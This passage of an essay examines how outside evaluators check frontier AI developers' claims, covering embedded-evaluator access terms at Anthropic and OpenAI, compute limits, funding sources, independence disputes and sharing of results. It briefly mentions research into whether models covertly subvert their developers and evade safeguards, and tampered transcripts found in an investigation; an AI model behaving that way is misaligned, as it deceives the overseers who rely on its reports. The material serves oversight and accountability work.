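Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, could remove several of these limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access to outside teams, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon did the same. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

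The letter's signatories ask companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, and to choose ones the companies do not own, govern or do other significant business with. They ask that evaluators keep editorial control, publish their methods and terms of access, and be protected from retaliation for unflattering findings. They also want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, including the same systems and tools and private conversations with staff. They did not list compute as a separate condition, though the tools would be of little use without it.

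Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that, in difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. Information that shows how risky a model is can also be what competitors most want to know. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

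Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive material.

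In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. The open letter would probably have allowed much of this redaction, since it accepts time-limited redactions to protect critical intellectual property.

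On November 13, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of one of OpenAI's agreements. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named all four assessors. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Selected terms |
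|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
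| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Conversations with staff matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards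 yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI is paying for Transluce's compute, so a shortage of compute does not explain the restrictions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is especially limiting, since Apollo and others argue that serious harm may start inside the company. The full findings will go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will have to rely on that committee to act. Transluce can at least report which requests OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions.

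Staff are scarce as well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to check a company of Anthropic's size, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Six people working for four months provide around 500 working days, far more than the 18 that three investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but six is still very few people to examine the work of a frontier developer.

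Extra staff would also take time to become useful. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders feasibly could. It argues that a specialist group can partly make up for this by building expertise in detecting deception and applying it at several companies. A rule against working at two companies at once would undermine that advantage, because every developer would need a separate team.

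### Claims too vague to check

Even a well-staffed team with full access and plenty of compute would need a definite claim to check, and Cotra argues that developers rarely make one. She adds that no company has published safety claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. She therefore thinks outside investigators should focus on producing evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them, as scientists do.

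Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Competitors could then learn which safety methods work, and scientists with no stake in a company's success could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly one. Cotra admits that her own team fell short of this in the Hugging Face investigation, since it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

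METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard this is in practice. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what it meant overall. Outside scientists would most need to see such ambiguous evidence for themselves.

The objection applies much less to other claims. A benchmark score or a figure for training compute is precise enough to check, given the right access. Even a vague claim can be worth examining, because a reviewer can ask whether the developer's evidence supports it. METR (2026) did this with the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development.

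Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model to argue that the risk was very low. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a field. Finding the flaws required non-public documents and people who understood surveys, but very little compute.

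Embedded work may also lead to more precise claims. One of the four statements Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Checking this statement is still far from a standard measurement. One clear transcript could refute it, but confirming it would require agreement on what counts as an attempt, records of all internal use, and a reader that misses very little.

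### Where access depends on the developer's compute

Rate limits are partly an access problem and partly a compute problem. When a developer raises an evaluator's limit, it gives up chip time that it could use to serve customers or train its next model.

OpenAI eventually let the Hugging Face investigators use 400 million tokens a minute. Running the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters constantly at that rate would take about 13,000 chips at 10% of their top speed. That is less than 1% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The actual number of chips was probably lower, because much of the work was reading transcripts, and chips process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text.

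A large developer can therefore give a few evaluators generous limits, though the request may come just before a release, when every team wants more chips. For a closed model, the compute that a verifier can use (R) depends on the limits the developer sets as well as on the verifier's budget. A donor's gift of $1.5 million for API usage buys a university 30 billion tokens of testing only if the developer lets the university use them in time.

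Deeper access can make up for some missing compute. Token probabilities reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask, and a tip from an employee could save a search through millions of transcripts. But some of the most useful access is expensive to use, since someone must pay to store activations and read logs. An agreement that grants 20 business days of access should therefore also state how many tokens the evaluator can use. At the 500,000 tokens a minute in the earlier example, four weeks of continuous testing would allow 20 billion tokens, a third fewer than the search for a 1-in-10,000 failure needs.

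## Who pays for the computing power that verifiers use

An evaluator with permission to run 30 billion tokens through a closed model still needs money to pay for them, $1.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The developer often pays. The main alternatives are philanthropists, governments and a common industry fund, but not all of their money would go to checking developers' claims.

### Credits from developers

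METR accepts free API credits from AI companies but refuses cash for its evaluations. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had stolen one of its API keys in March and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, which gives some idea of how much these credits can be worth.

The developer had given METR the credits, so the $600,000 was their commercial value and not a direct financial loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR missed the theft partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens and produce so many errors that the extra activity did not stand out. METR also received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

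A gift like this costs the developer less to provide than its list price. At Anthropic's recent ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure spending (1.72), $600,000 of usage would cost a developer about $350,000 or less. The extra cost is little more than electricity if the chips would otherwise have been idle, but the developer could lose up to $600,000 in sales if paying customers were waiting to use them.

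The list price is the relevant figure for the evaluator, which would have to pay it if the credits stopped. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of credits, about 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in six months, so METR could have paid that amount itself. AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits, had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The same investigation would have taken about 5% of that. A university group with a $300,000 grant could not have paid for it.

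AVERI also refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. But it accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Having six donors protects AVERI less against losing one of them than it would if they gave cash. An evaluator can replace a lost cash grant with money from anyone, but it can't use Google's credits to test a model that only OpenAI offers.

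A developer that supplies the compute can usually also read the test questions, since evaluators send them through its API. AVERI and Google tried a way to prevent this in the summer of 2026. AVERI ran unused questions from a safety benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an encrypted part of Google's cloud, where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's parameters. The test needed only one H100 chip, and the encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

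Brundage said AVERI took no payment for this work. The test still relied on Google, whose own services confirmed that the hardware was running the approved code. AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially, so the public learned that the method worked but not how the model scored.

### The dispute over independence

Gyges argues that evaluators who accept tokens are not financially independent, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell. Gyges is sure METR would never resell its credits, but notes that they would sell for millions of dollars.

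Gyges also objects to the sources of METR's cash. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR split off, and later a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that the RAND money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

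AVERI has similar ties. Its first funders included Coefficient Giving and some current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no executives. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies. Other critics object to the philanthropists. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Replacing company money with donations would therefore not satisfy everyone.

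Credits are less corrupting than cash in one respect, because METR can't use them to pay salaries. The greater danger is that an evaluator softens its findings for fear of losing the credits. If a developer provides benefits worth F a year, and an unflattering report raises the chance of losing them by Δ, publishing the report has an expected cost of F × Δ. For $1 million of credits and a 20-percentage-point increase in the risk, the expected cost is $200,000.

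Refusing cash reduces F, but F also includes access to unreleased models and internal records, which METR couldn't buy. An evaluator that paid for every token would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. METR disclosed this in a note on independence at the top of the post. Its November assessment of Anthropic had better terms, because METR could say where the company had redacted the text.

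METR has published serious criticisms of companies that give it credits, including its critique of Anthropic's survey. But outsiders can't tell what it would have written without the credits.

How independent an evaluator needs to be should also depend on its role. Free credits are a smaller problem for a research group developing new tests than for an organisation that the public relies on to check a company. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges objects most strongly to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

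The AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes safeguards that would still allow developers to pay. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any reward that depends on their findings. Funding arrangements would also give them confidence that they will still be funded after an unflattering report, which would reduce Δ. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially. By that standard, Anthropic should be wary of appointing a small group that could not work without Anthropic's credits.

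### Evaluators that charge developers

Unlike METR, the research nonprofit FAR.AI charges developers for its services. It offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies, and says it has strict safeguards for its independence. FAR.AI states on a page titled *We are committed to transparency* that it charges to avoid subsidising private companies. When a nonprofit tests a model for free, its donors pay for work that the developer could easily afford.

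Fees can also pay for staff, which credits cannot. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies had already announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. That partnership is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

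Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with AI companies and government agencies, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

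In December 2024 OpenAI announced that an early version of o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. It noted that OpenAI may have used more compute, a stronger scaffold or a different set of problems. So an evaluator can take a developer's money and still publish a result that embarrasses the developer. Keeping OpenAI's funding secret did more damage than the funding itself, because readers of the December announcement could not take OpenAI's role into account.

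### Public computing power

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments "substantially increase" funding of compute for academics, so that people with no financial stake in the result could check industry's claims. Companies already donated compute to universities, but Brundage and colleagues thought these programmes were not a reliable long-term solution because they would grow and shrink with the companies' fortunes. Governments could negotiate lower prices by buying in bulk, or build their own machines.

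Governments have since invested heavily in public computing. In January 2023, an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. A year later, the National Science Foundation began a smaller pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Companies provided much of the pilot's resources, including $30 million from Nvidia, mostly in computing, and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, so even in this public programme, the credits for testing OpenAI's models came from the company itself.

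Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. In September 2025, Germany inaugurated JUPITER, a European supercomputer with about 24,000 of the same chips. The European Union also funds "AI factories", which help start-ups and researchers use its supercomputers to develop AI.

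Isambard-AI has only about 0.3% as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but that is enough for some very large checks. If its chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's, Isambard-AI could repeat DeepSeek-V3's entire training run in about three weeks.

A researcher would first have to win that much computing time, and none of these programmes exists mainly to check developers' claims. The American pilot's first call for projects prioritised trustworthy AI, but also health, the environment and infrastructure. Scientists modelling the climate or designing drugs can promise new discoveries, while successfully repeating V3's training would mostly confirm what DeepSeek had already published. Governments that want academics to check closed models also have to set aside money for API usage or negotiate access.

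Governments also fund verification more directly, through their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and priority access to the country's public supercomputers. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received up to $10 million in the 2024 federal budget. METR estimates that a thorough two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million. At that price, the British institute's whole budget would pay for about eight inquiries a year, and the American center's for at most one.

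UK AISI argues that independent evaluations are often more legitimate because the evaluators have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to study. A government body does not rely on developers to pay its staff. But governments want AI companies to invest in their countries, and their evaluators often depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. UK AISI also thinks evaluation science is not yet mature enough for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, so a larger budget alone would not make certification possible.

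### Rules that make developers pay

Kahn reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. The code also says evaluation teams should have adequate compute budgets, including enough for long runs and repeats. Free access removes the largest expense for many academics, but they still need funding for their salaries.

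Much depends on what counts as "adequate". The Hugging Face investigators found the tampered transcripts only after OpenAI gave them more data and raised their token limit tenfold, but a developer could have argued in good faith that the original limit was adequate.

American rules focus more on hiring auditors. In September 2026, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. According to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. In both cases, the wording suggests that each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

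Financial auditing shows the danger of this arrangement. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron for both auditing and consulting, and approved accounts that were seriously misleading. Brundage cites financial auditing as a warning against drifting into a system where companies fund their auditors and standards are weak. He has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or that a rule could specify that "auditees can pay but not select", so that somebody else chooses the auditor.

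A common fund could be large without costing developers much. A charge of 0.1% on OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would raise about $50 million. In the formula above, a fund would reduce Δ because no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. That holds only if companies can't leave the fund after a bad report and don't control the people who distribute the money. Even then, the industry as a whole might prefer lenient evaluators.

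A fund would also have to buy tokens from the company under investigation. If the fund paid list prices, part of each developer's contribution would come back as revenue. It would be simpler to require developers to supply the tokens for free, as the European code does, and use the fund for staff and independent computers. Evaluators would still need protection from developers that slow down their access.

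### Sharing results

Evaluators could also save money by not paying repeatedly for the same tests. Hugging Face describes how a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist may each run similar models on the same benchmark, then publish only a final score. An independent reproduction of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $46,000, slightly more than the original.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has created Every Eval Ever, a common format for recording each test in enough detail for others to reuse. It includes software that converts results from popular testing tools into this format and checks that the records are complete. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection hosted by Hugging Face.

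Suppose four groups each want to test an agent on PaperBench, which costs $9,500 for all 20 papers. Working separately, they would spend $38,000 in total. If one group ran the full test and shared its records, and the other three each repeated two papers, the total would be $12,350. If all four ran the full test and combined their results, they would still spend $38,000, but each group would get four runs per paper while paying for only one.

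Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. For verification, though, the saving depends on who produced the results. An outsider who reuses a developer's records is still trusting the developer. Repeating two papers might not expose a false record, because agents' results vary. Records from independent evaluators are more useful, since other outsiders can rely on them without rerunning everything.

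Sharing also carries risks. Developers may train on published questions and answers, which would inflate later scores. Confidential results can leak too. In May 2026, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data, including some from sensitive models that METR had put in the database by mistake. An outside security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it.

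### What public money could buy instead

The ways of paying differ most in what a developer can do to an evaluator it dislikes.

| Who pays | Example of scale | What the developer can still do | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through credits | $400,000 in one investigation | Stop the credits or withdraw access | Tokens only |
| Developer, through fees | Set by contract | Choose another evaluator next time | Tokens and staff |
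| Philanthropists | $71 million in commitments to METR in six months | Withdraw access | Whatever the evaluator needs |
| Government, through public machines | 5,448 chips at Isambard-AI | Withhold closed models | Mostly other research |
| Government, through its own evaluators | About £66 million a year for UK AISI | Limit voluntary access | Tests, staff and safety research |
| Industry, through a common fund | $50 million from a 0.1% charge on OpenAI's compute | Withdraw access, or leave a voluntary fund | Whatever the fund's managers choose |

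Governments could instead spend the money for academic compute on other kinds of checking. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $10 million would pay for about a month on a machine the size of Isambard-AI. The same amount would pay for about 1,000 PaperBench evaluations, or would fund an organisation like AVERI for about 18 months. AVERI planned to spend $13 million over two years on 14 staff and other costs.

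The month of chips could be worth buying to check open-weight models, but it would do little for closed ones. Developers of closed models can supply the tokens for a tiny fraction of their budgets, and legally requiring them to do so would cost the public almost nothing. Governments could then spend more on skilled evaluators, although companies often outbid them for the same people.

Paying for more tests is also less worthwhile if developers ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response.

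Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true share they ignored is probably lower. Governments did not do much better. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one led to binding action. They suggest formal procedures, like those in the food, drug and transport industries, for responding to findings and checking repairs. Such procedures would need officials to enforce them but hardly any computing power, and could make evaluators' existing tests more useful.
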